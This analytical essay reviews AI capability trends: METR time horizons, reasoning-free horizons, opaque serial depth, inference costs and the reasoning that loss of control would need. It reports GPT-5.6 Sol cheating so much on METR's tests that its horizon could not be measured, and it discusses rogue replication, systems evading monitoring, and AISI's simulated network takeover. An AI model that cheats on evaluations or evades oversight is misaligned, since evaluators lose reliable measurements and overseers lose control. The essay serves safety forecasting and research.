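On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The old method penalised steep curves, so every curve came out slightly too shallow and the strongest models' 50% horizons came out too long. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Opus 4.6's value in the table includes the correction but Opus 4.5's doesn't, so the gap between them should be somewhat larger than the table shows.

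The individual horizon estimates are imprecise. For Opus 4.5, METR's 95% interval ran from just under three hours to just over twelve. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that the intervals for GPT-4 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though users could easily tell that Sonnet was better. The growth rate is more reliable than any single estimate because most of the error is shared across models. If METR happens to pick tasks that are easy for their length, every model's horizon goes up.

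### Three doubling times

METR gives a different doubling time for each starting date.

| Models included | Doubling time on the old tasks | Doubling time on the new tasks | Growth per year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The main reason for the difference is that horizons grew faster after the middle of 2024. GPT-4o's horizon was only about half a doubling longer than that of GPT-4, which came out fourteen months earlier. Starting the trend line in 2024 instead of 2023 leaves out most of that slow period.

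The new tasks also made recent progress look faster. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused the old values for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

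The 89-day figure is the most important one for anyone expecting dangerous AI soon, but it is based on the least data. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in their own version of it because it covered only seven leading models. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* says that growth has sped up but predicts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

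Part of the speed-up may come from the tasks themselves. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models. They estimated how hard each task is for AI instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A small improvement in this range can therefore double a model's time horizon several times. The leading models crossed the range between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, just when the trend became steeper. But this can't explain the growth from one hour to twelve, where they found that difficulty rises normally with task length.

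### Why the record is hard to read after February 2026

By early 2026, models could do most of METR's tasks, none of which takes people more than 30 hours. In January, only 31 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. According to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), METR's rule for fitting the trend leaves out models above that level, so even a very large further gain wouldn't change the published doubling time.

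Near this limit, small choices in the analysis have large effects. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, even though the changed results were strictly better. In its actual results, Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the public tasks cut the model's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because it had done very well on five public tasks in machine-learning research. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them.

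The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The longest tasks are therefore likely to include some that people did unusually slowly or whose length researchers overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

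In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. R&D World reports that METR got three incompatible results, depending on how it treated the attempts that involved cheating. The horizon is about 11.3 hours if they count as failures, which is METR's usual rule, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* attributes that wide interval to the loss of some of the most informative tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three results robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

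In Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 account, the last model on the chart is still Mythos, which METR added on 8 May 2026. The series therefore provides little information about models released since then.

### Success 80% of the time

Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons but grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days compared with every 207. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that by March 2026, METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the original tasks were about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, a narrower gap than METR had first estimated.

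Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a little over an hour, about one-eleventh of its 50% horizon. Some of this gap probably comes from the shape of the curve METR fits. METR found that other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. With both changes at their largest, Opus 4.6 would have a 50% horizon of about eight hours and an 80% horizon of about two hours, which is close to the older ratio. Because METR fits only two numbers per model, doing better on very hard tasks can lower a model's estimated 80% horizon.

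### Other kinds of work

Time horizons vary widely between kinds of work. METR found that they were similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at its screen, partly because models are poor at interpreting images. It still found that horizons grew roughly exponentially in these other fields.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, examines a case closer to Harth's concerns in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He interprets OpenAI's results on its own research tasks as showing a horizon that has stayed at about 15 minutes. A horizon that short is plausible, given how much horizons vary. The lack of growth is more surprising, because Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on tasks with more of the complications of real work but improved on them at a similar rate to tasks with fewer.

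However, a program could score even the messier of those tasks. Developers can train models on any task that a program can score, and METR admits that this makes it hard to build a test that doesn't overstate performance in real jobs. METR also found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Progress could therefore be fast on METR's tasks and slow in research, as the rejected papers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues would suggest. Naam is one analyst interpreting one company's tasks, so this interpretation is a reason to doubt that METR's trend applies to research, but not a reason to doubt the trend itself.

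### The record against the forecasts of February 2025

If models gain steps at a constant rate, as Harth expected, and the time a task takes humans rises with the square of the number of steps, each doubling of the horizon should take longer than the last. A curve of this kind through GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026 gives a horizon of about five and a half hours in February 2025. Steady doubling between the same two models gives about two hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour, with an upper limit of 1 hour 46 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled faster later in these three years, whereas Harth's claim, on this assumption, implies that doubling should have slowed.

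The trend is much less clear over shorter periods. After Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the next doubling took about two months. Horizons then doubled every four and a half months from o3 to GPT-5, and every six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5. In November 2025, this could reasonably have been read as the slowdown Harth predicted, but Opus 4.6 then more than doubled the horizon in under three months. Such swings are to be expected, because for much of 2025 the leading models had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR's original set had only 14 tasks, according to *How to game the METR plot*.

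A forecast of doubling every four to six months was more accurate. At that rate, one hour in February 2025 would grow to between four and eight hours a year later. METR's headline figure of twelve hours is above this range, but its figure from private tasks alone is within it. Growth also outpaced the older trend. The forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, whose author works at METR, used the 2019–2025 rate to project that the best model's time horizon would be somewhat under 20 hours at the end of 2026, but Mythos had already reached at least 16 hours by May.

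If the time a task takes humans rises with the square of the number of steps, the jump that Harth considered possible would have taken time horizons past 1,000 hours by June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol's measured horizon is far below that, even when cheating is counted as success.

### Human time is not a count of steps

All of these comparisons depend on how human time rises with the number of steps, which nobody has measured. The table assumes that models could take 4 steps in February 2025, as Harth guessed, and shows what the growth from one hour to twelve would mean under three assumptions about this relationship.

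| How human time rises | Steps in February 2025 | Steps in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the steps | 4 | 48 |
| With the square of the steps | 4 | 14 |
| By 25% for each extra step | 4 | 15 |

Under the first assumption, models gained steps almost fast enough to make the jump from 4 to 1,000 in two years. Under the last assumption, they gained about one step a month, which fits Harth's claim. METR's data can therefore rule out that claim only when combined with an assumption about human time.

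A longer horizon may not require more reasoning steps. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 failed 12 times because it kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so only twice. Faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic accounted for 6 of GPT-4's failures and 7 of o1's, though o1's failures were on harder tasks. GPT-4 gave up too early 8 times, and o1 did so 16 times. These samples are small, but they suggest that some of the growth in horizon came from models learning to try something else after a mistake. Harth's argument for slow progress depends on models not acquiring this ability.

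The time a task takes people also depends on which people METR chooses. When it tested a few tasks from its own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times. A one-hour horizon therefore means an hour's work for somebody new to the project, which could take an expert who knows it well a few minutes.

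### Straight lines and curves

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines scores on dozens of benchmarks into one number. It rises roughly in a straight line, while METR's horizon rises faster and faster. Epoch gives scores of about 126 for GPT-4, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for Astra in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). It puts growth since 2024 at about 14 or 15 points a year.

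The two measures describe much the same progress. In both, a model's success depends on the difference between its ability and the difficulty of the test. Epoch reports the ability itself, while in METR's formula ability is the logarithm of the horizon, so each equal gain in ability multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, Epoch's index rose by 24 points and the horizon doubled about six times, or once every four points. At that rate, Astra's extra 17 points would mean about four more doublings and a horizon of around 60 hours. No existing METR task is long enough to check this, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising in the same way with the time humans need on longer tasks.

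Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly from METR's results, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's published horizons. So a fairly straight line in ability becomes exponential growth when converted into hours.

Neither scale has a natural unit of capability. Measured in hours, the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all the progress from the earliest language models to Opus 4.5, but few people would say that capability grew that much between the two versions. Equal gains on the index may not be equally important either, since the size of a point depends on the curve Epoch assumes between ability and benchmark scores. Epoch and METR both found that progress sped up in 2024, but Epoch's finding only weakly confirms METR's, because test developers tend to aim at what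 the next models might manage. METR says it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years.

A forecast about particular tasks avoids this problem. The reader who expected steady doubling predicted that models would reach 70% success on eight-hour software tasks no earlier than February 2028. Two years before that date, Opus 4.6 had a success rate of about 56% on tasks of that length, according to METR's curve. The reader's test is harder, though, because its tasks are closer to real jobs and its engineers would probably get more done in eight hours than METR's participants.

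## How much of the progress comes from written reasoning

When a model's time horizon grows from one hour to twelve, the cause may be longer chains of thought or more work done in each pass through the model's layers. Developers can extend written reasoning as long as someone pays for the tokens, but the work done in a single pass is harder to extend because the number of layers is fixed.

### The limit on a single pass

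*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that one pass through a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, assuming the model stores its intermediate numbers with limited precision. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve these problems for inputs of any length, provided the circuit can grow wider. Transformers have this limit because they do so much work in parallel, which is also why developers can train them at enormous scale. Any other design that scales as well will probably have a similar limit.

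He and colleagues use a list of rearrangements of five objects in their experiments. To find the final order, a network can combine the rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A list of 1,024 takes ten rounds, and a list of about a million takes twenty. The number of rounds grows with the list, and computer scientists believe no method avoids this, so a network with a fixed number of layers must fail on a long enough list. But twenty rounds isn't many for a network with a hundred layers, so the theorem doesn't explain why a particular model fails on a short list. Other problems probably need far more depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning a series of decisions whose results are partly random, which shallow circuits can't do in general if some widely believed conjectures are true.

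Writing lifts the limit because each new token is fed back into the model's first layer. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much chains of different lengths add to what a transformer can compute, and a survey, *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), summarises their results. A chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little. If the chain grows in proportion to the input, the model can recognise any regular language, meaning it can answer any yes-or-no question that a machine with a fixed number of internal states could answer by reading the input once. For example, five objects have only 120 possible orders, so a machine with 120 states can track them, and so can a model that writes as it goes. Longer chains add more, and with a suitable prompt, a transformer of fixed size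 can in principle carry out any computation if it writes enough.

These proofs concern what a transformer could do with the right weights. They don't show that training will find those weights.

### Opaque serial depth

Theorems about ever-longer inputs don't give a figure for a particular model, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined opaque serial depth. This is the length of the longest computation a model can do without producing anything people can read along the way. To calculate it, they rewrite the network as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and mark the points that people can read. The depth is the longest path between marked points in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. The size limit excludes a giant table with a stored answer for every possible input.

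A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output has a depth of 9. A multiplication counts as one operation, and so does the simple function that each hidden unit applies. Adding four numbers counts as two, because the network can add two pairs at once and then add the results. The first hidden layer therefore has a depth of 2, the second 4 and the output 3.

For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the same method gives an opaque serial depth of at most 11,662. This is only an upper bound because nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to it. If the model writes 1,000 tokens, its longest chain of dependent operations can exceed 11 million, but its opaque serial depth is still at most 11,662 because people can read every token. These figures are counts of arithmetic operations, and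 one reasoning step may take a great many of them.

The result depends heavily on what people can read. Google's DiffusionGemma fills a block of text with random tokens and then revises the whole block several times, instead of writing one token after another. Each revision passes on the current tokens and a list of numbers for each position that people can't read directly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) gives upper bounds on the depth with and without assuming that people can interpret these numbers.

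| Model | Opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B, which writes one token at a time | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read what passes between revisions | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma, if they can't | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

The highest figure assumes 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would cut the depth to about a third. To test whether 1.1 was justified, the researchers restricted the numbers at each position to represent only the eight most likely tokens. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Most of the more likely tokens were guesses at the final text at that position or nearby. For this model, 1.1 is therefore probably closer to the truth than 28.6, though Engels and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for later designs.

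Among models whose design is public, depth has grown slowly. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different definition and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 × log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, and S is the length of the text in tokens. A model with 100 layers, a d of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600. Doubling d adds only 400 to the depth, whereas doubling the number of layers doubles it. None of the open models that write chains of thought has a depth above 17,000.

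OpenAI doesn't publish its designs, but its chief scientist has said that the depth of its current leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think it's plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. GPT-5's time horizon was about 60 times GPT-4's, and if Sheffield and colleagues are right, greater depth explains almost none of that growth.

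### Three minutes without writing

Models can also improve without becoming deeper, if training makes better use of the same layers. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (June 2026), Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured how much models have improved this way. Their study extends a smaller one from December 2025 by Ryan Greenblatt, who is also a co-author of the new one.

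The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and safety-related tasks such as hiding messages in text. Prompts and format restrictions stopped the models from writing any reasoning before they answered. The main trend is based mostly on questions with short answers, so the models had only a few forward passes to work with.

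They measured the difficulty of each question in two ways. One was the time a person needs with pencil, paper and a calculator. For some benchmarks they had such times or ran small trials, and for the rest they used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7. The other was the length of the shortest chain of thought that reached the right answer in eight attempts by OpenAI's o3-mini. They left out questions that o3-mini never solved. For both measures, they calculated a 50% horizon in the same way as METR.

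| Measure of difficulty | GPT-5.5 | Doubling time (95% interval) | Projection for 2028 | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | about 3 minutes | 373 days (167–691) | about 7 minutes | about 25 minutes |
| o3-mini's reasoning tokens | about 1,500 | 437 days (341–571) | about 3,700 | about 12,000 |

Even at the slow end of the interval, the horizon would reach almost 10 minutes by 2030. The token measure has a narrower interval, partly because the researchers didn't include uncertainty about the token counts.

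The data are weakest for long tasks. A reader of the study pointed out that only one task in the main set, from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark on which models try to catch sabotage by other AI agents, takes people more than half an hour. Another reader noticed that Claude Opus 4.7 did well on questions that take people under a minute or an hour, but badly on those that take five minutes. The hour-long task may be easier for models than its length suggests, because a person has to read a long record from beginning to end while a model processes all of it in parallel.

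In reply, the researchers reported that leaving out any one benchmark didn't materially change the doubling time. Adding longer tasks, in which models write code or use tools over many turns, didn't change the trend much either, but those tasks give a model places to reason in writing, such as comments in its code. When the researchers used only questions with measured human times, the doubling time was 349 days, with an interval of 166 to 1,883 days. The estimates of the best models' horizons are also very uncertain, ranging from about 20 seconds to about an hour. The evidence that horizons are growing is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the projection of 25 minutes in 2030, which is close to the range where the main set has only one task.

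A three-minute horizon also doesn't mean a model can do everything a person can do in three minutes. One reader reported that without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 couldn't reliably count down while replacing multiples of seven with another word, even for numbers below 100. Some of the benchmarks test factual recall, where models far outperform people, so part of the three minutes reflects knowledge rather than reasoning. But Ward and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound, because reasoning models may do unusually badly when forced to answer at once.

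The series also stops before Astra, which hardly needed written reasoning to do well on ARC-AGI-3. That is a reason to doubt that GPT-5.5 still marks the limit of what models can do without written reasoning, although Astra could keep a record of its earlier moves, so the result doesn't test a single pass. Some reports suggest that Astra runs text through the same layers more than once, which would make it easier for OpenAI to add depth. Added depth could make the horizon without written reasoning jump above the trend.

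### Growth with and without writing

For comparison, Ward and colleagues use a doubling time of 182 days for METR's horizons, which are measured with no limit on how much models can write. Until GPT-4, horizons with and without writing grew at similar rates. They conclude that most of the gains since then have come from written reasoning.

If both rates held, the advantage from writing would itself grow exponentially. After t days, the horizon with writing has doubled t ÷ 182 times and the horizon without it t ÷ 373 times. The ratio between them therefore doubles every

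1 ÷ (1/182 − 1/373) ≈ 355 days

The table repeats the calculation with METR's faster doubling times for recent models. Its last column shows how many doublings occur without written reasoning for every 100 with it.

| Doubling time with writing | The advantage from writing doubles every | Doublings without writing per 100 with it |
|---|---|---|
| 182 days | 355 days | 49 |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 202 days | 35 |
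| 89 days (models since 2024) | 117 days | 24 |

On these figures, writing would account for between half and three-quarters of the growth. But the interval around the 373-day doubling time without writing is wide, from 167 to 691 days. In the first row, the advantage from writing would double every 247 days if the true figure were 691 days. If it were 167 days, the advantage would be shrinking, because horizons would be growing slightly faster without writing than with it.

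The comparison is only illustrative because the two series use different tasks. METR tests mainly software projects, while the study of models without written reasoning uses mainly short questions from many fields. Claude Opus 4.6's twelve-hour horizon on METR's tasks is 240 times GPT-5.5's three minutes in that study, but much of the gap could come from the choice of tasks, since METR's horizons vary widely between fields. Researchers couldn't simply repeat METR's tests with reasoning switched off, because a model can work things out in the program it writes.

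The two sources of progress also depend on each other. A model that makes fewer mistakes in each pass can write a much longer chain of reasoning before it goes wrong, so better passes cause some of the gains that appear only when models write. The benefit of writing is clearest when models do the same task with and without it, as in the addition test by Sinha and colleagues, where DeepSeek's models got much further when they wrote out their reasoning.

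Growth has been slower when models answer at once, without written reasoning. If this is a fair test of thought generation, it fits Harth's view that improving thought generation alone brings diminishing returns. But it also means that the contribution of written reasoning, his substitute for thought assessment, has grown faster, although he expected models to gain steps only slowly.

### Paying for longer chains

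Longer chains of reasoning cost more every time somebody uses the model. In *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, Ord separated what reinforcement learning adds at a fixed chain length from what it adds by making longer chains useful. On the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, training raised the score by 6 percentage points without lengthening the chains. It also taught the model to use chains up to 30 times as long, which added another 28 points. Longer chains therefore supplied 82% of the gain, at up to 30 times the cost per answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, training added 9 points at a fixed length, but most of the improvement again came from longer chains.

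Ord also found that many benchmark scores rise from about 20% to about 80% when a model gets 100 times as much inference compute, the computing power it uses to answer. Scaling up reinforcement learning helped less. On an American mathematics competition, 100 times as much of this training raised the score of OpenAI's o1 only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, developers would need about 10,000 times as much training to match the gain from 100 times as much inference.

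He took these slopes from OpenAI's charts, which had no numbers on the horizontal axis. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that this is thin evidence for a figure like 10,000. It cites an experiment in which a newer training method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method behind R1, though the experiment used much less computing power than OpenAI did. However, Epoch AI accepts that reinforcement learning lets models do new tasks largely by helping them use longer outputs, and that it doesn't seem to fit more steps into each pass.

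Developers can't keep making answers a hundred times more expensive. In October 2025, Ord argued that the cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly exhausted too, and that this should lengthen AI timelines. METR's time horizons and Epoch's capabilities index don't yet show progress slowing.

Part of the growth in cost is also unavoidable, because longer tasks take more work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* recommends comparing a model's cost with that of a person doing the same task. Suppose a person earns $100 an hour, and a model does a one-hour task for $5 and a ten-hour task for $50. The model's cost rises tenfold but stays at 5% of the person's. If the ten-hour task cost $800 instead, the model would cost 80% as much as the person, and its cost could rise only a little more before it matched the person's.

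The post's author suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the cheaper kind, but its charts use invented data. The author thinks models might also keep improving at easily checked work at a much worse rate, such as eight times the computing power for each doubling of the time horizon. Four doublings would then take 4,096 times as much computing power for tasks 16 times as long, so the cost relative to a person would rise 256-fold.

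Researchers can find out which kind of growth is happening by checking whether costs are rising faster than time horizons. Ord suggests in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that they may be. Epoch AI replies that he looked only at models that were the best available at release, so he missed how much cheaper the same results later became.

### Whether the cost lasts

Costs fall partly because expensive reasoning can become training data. In a process called distillation, a developer lets a strong model reason at length, keeps the answers that pass a check, and trains a cheaper model to imitate them. The developer pays for the long reasoning once, and everyone who uses the cheaper model benefits. A reader of Ord's work used this to argue that training can later produce the gains that now come from inference.

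Distillation works best where a program or a person can tell good answers from bad ones. The distilled model may still have to write out its reasoning. Some researchers have trained models to do several written steps in a single pass, but as Sheffield and colleagues note, this doesn't make the pass deeper. The training saves tokens only while the steps fit within the model's existing layers.

Epoch AI gives an example of how quickly the cost of a fixed result can fall. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 got the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or a little over fivefold per year. Epoch's rough estimate is that the cost of a fixed result falls fivefold to tenfold a year for AI in general. At that rate, an answer that now costs 100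 times too much would become affordable in two to three years.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) also found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen rapidly, although much of the progress at the frontier came from more expensive models. Benchmarks may exaggerate the savings because, according to Epoch AI, distilled models do disproportionately well on them and seem more brittle in other work. Epoch AI also suggests that models below some size may be too small for general agentic tasks, however well developers train them.

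Customer prices can also rise while computing costs fall. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reports that generating text has become cheaper, but quotes the head of the AI company Writer as expecting AI developers to raise prices when they go public. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage of computing power will make the most capable models more expensive, especially for agents that work through long texts, while ordinary users move to smaller models that soon catch up with today's best. If so, the longest chains of reasoning will be available first to developers and to customers who can pay, and to everybody else some years later.

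## How much reasoning loss of control would take

Harth writes in *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* that AI "will not kill everyone without sequential reasoning". This is hard to dispute for an AI system acting on its own, because any plan for escaping human control has steps that depend on earlier ones. But the claim implies only that some sequential reasoning is necessary, and a sequential plan could have four steps or 4,000.

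The amount of reasoning needed also depends on how the harm comes about. People could misuse a model, AI systems could take over AI research and build far more capable successors, or a system could act against the people who run it. Harth's claim is about the last of these.

| Route | Length of reasoning | Reliability | Freedom from oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by people | Short pieces may be enough, because people make the plan and join the pieces together | Can be low if people notice failures and try again | The user is on the model's side, so only the developer's safeguards stand in the way |
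| Automated AI research | Long projects, including choosing what to try | Moderate, because a failed experiment costs only time and money | Nearly complete, because human checking limits the speed |
| A system acting against its operators | Long enough to gain resources and keep them while people respond | Very high at any step that could expose the plan | The system has to evade it or disable it |

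### What each route needs

Harth treats misuse separately and suggests that one could count it as AI enhancing human intelligence. The distinction matters for forecasting danger because a person misusing a model can choose the goal, divide up the work and throw away bad answers, so the model only has to reason correctly from one human check to the next.

Longer reasoning may therefore do little to open this route. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on their knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Scores ranged only from 0.58 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models differed much more in cyberattack skill and in their ability to work alone. The smallest, Qwen3-14B, knew about as much about these hazards as the others but was far worse at acting on that knowledge. Such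 tests don't show that a beginner could do the laboratory work, but a small model that can't carry out a long plan may still know things that a person could misuse.

Automated research needs much more independence. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, METR treated a more than tenfold speed-up of AI researchers as a precursor to an AI takeover. Suppose a researcher needs ten hours to write a program and one hour to check a model's version. Even if the model writes instantly, the researcher is only ten times as fast. METR thinks checking and correcting code in detail takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. A tenfold speed-up would therefore require models to do nearly all the engineering with minimal oversight.

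Mistakes matter less in research than in an escape, because an AI doing research can repeat a failed experiment. The greater obstacle may be judgement, as in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, where agents did all the engineering but reviewers rejected their papers. The reader who expected steady doubling told Harth that full automation of AI research would probably come before any AI takeover, and gave full automation about a 35% chance within five years. If that order is right, today's designs could lead to a takeover by becoming good enough at research to produce systems capable of one, even if they never become capable of one themselves.

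METR's other precursor is rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire the resources they need to run independently of people, keep them and avoid being shut down. Police and fraud investigators would be working against such a system, so METR expects that it would have to carry out much more complex operations, much more reliably, than METR's tests require. METR noted that agents at the time could solve many hour-long programming tasks but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR did not assess whether models incapable of either precursor might still sabotage work inside an AI company.

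### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The closest thing to a count of dangerous steps comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which built a simulated company network that takes an attacker 32 steps to explore and completely take over. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

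If all 32 steps were equally hard and errors were independent and final, the two Mythos results would give the following step accuracies:

0.3^(1/32) ≈ 96.3%

0.6^(1/32) ≈ 98.4%

The error rate per step would have fallen from 3.7% to 1.6% between two versions of the same model, enough to double the success rate.

The averages suggest that some steps are harder than others. A model that got each step right 96.3% of the time and stopped at its first error would complete about 18 steps on average, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. Opus 4.6's average of 16 implies an accuracy of about 95.3%, so it should have finished about a fifth of its attempts. It finished none of ten, which would happen by chance about one time in eleven. Both results would make sense if attempts tended to fail at a few hard steps late in the attack. Pushkin and Abbé found a similar pattern in puzzles, but the samples here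 are too small to be sure.

A model could also recover from a failure by trying something else, up to a limit of 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, and AISI expected it to improve with a larger budget. Extra tokens wouldn't have helped if a single error had ended each attempt. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65% for the first version and from 26% to 88% for the second, so the improvement is uncertain.

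These steps are also not reasoning steps in Harth's sense. Twenty hours divided into 32 steps is an average of about 38 minutes of expert work per step, which is enough time for many inferences. AISI got the number 32 from how it divided up one attack, and a designer using finer divisions could have described the same attack in 300 steps.

The conditions were also much easier than those a system acting against its operators would face. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once given access, which is better evidence about whether people could misuse the model than about whether it could escape.

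### How fast cyber horizons are growing

AISI also measures time horizons on a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, using a success rate of 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons on these tasks were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. In May, AISI couldn't say whether they marked a new, faster trend.

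These tasks are now almost too easy to measure the best models. Only six take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The task lengths are also uncertain, because AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

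The results suggest that models are past the early stages in at least one dangerous field, hacking. They can already carry out attacks that would take an expert days, at least against an undefended target. But hacking may not be representative of other dangerous fields, because a program can confirm that an attack has worked, and models have improved fastest on work that can be checked this way.

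### The same models with and without reasoning

Longer reasoning might also change what a model tries to do. Huang and colleagues studied this as part of a wider attempt to predict loss of control from cheaper tests. They borrowed from criminology the idea that harmful conduct needs a motive, the ability to act and weak control. They gave each model 29 tasks covering 13 traits, such as power-seeking, hacking ability and deception, and averaged the results into three scores:

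loss-of-control score = misaligned motive × harmful capability × evasion of monitoring

Because the three scores are multiplied, a model with a strong motive and great ability still gets a low total if it can't evade monitoring. The 13 models' totals ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. These totals aren't probabilities. For example, a model that scored about 0.55 on each of the three parts would get a total of 0.17.

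The researchers repeated the tests on three of the Qwen models with reasoning switched off, for a total of 16 configurations. Scores for misaligned motive were 18% to 33% higher with reasoning on. In one model, the score was 0.29 without reasoning and 0.39 with it. The largest increase was in a preference for AI systems over equally good human alternatives. Capability generally rose too, especially the ability to work alone.

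Reasoning seems to make these models both more capable and somewhat more inclined to choose badly. But without reasoning, that model still scored roughly three-quarters as high on motive. The motive score also includes flattery and a preference for AI-written text, which are very different from planning to escape. The researchers only turned reasoning on or off, so the comparison can't show how many steps make a model dangerous.

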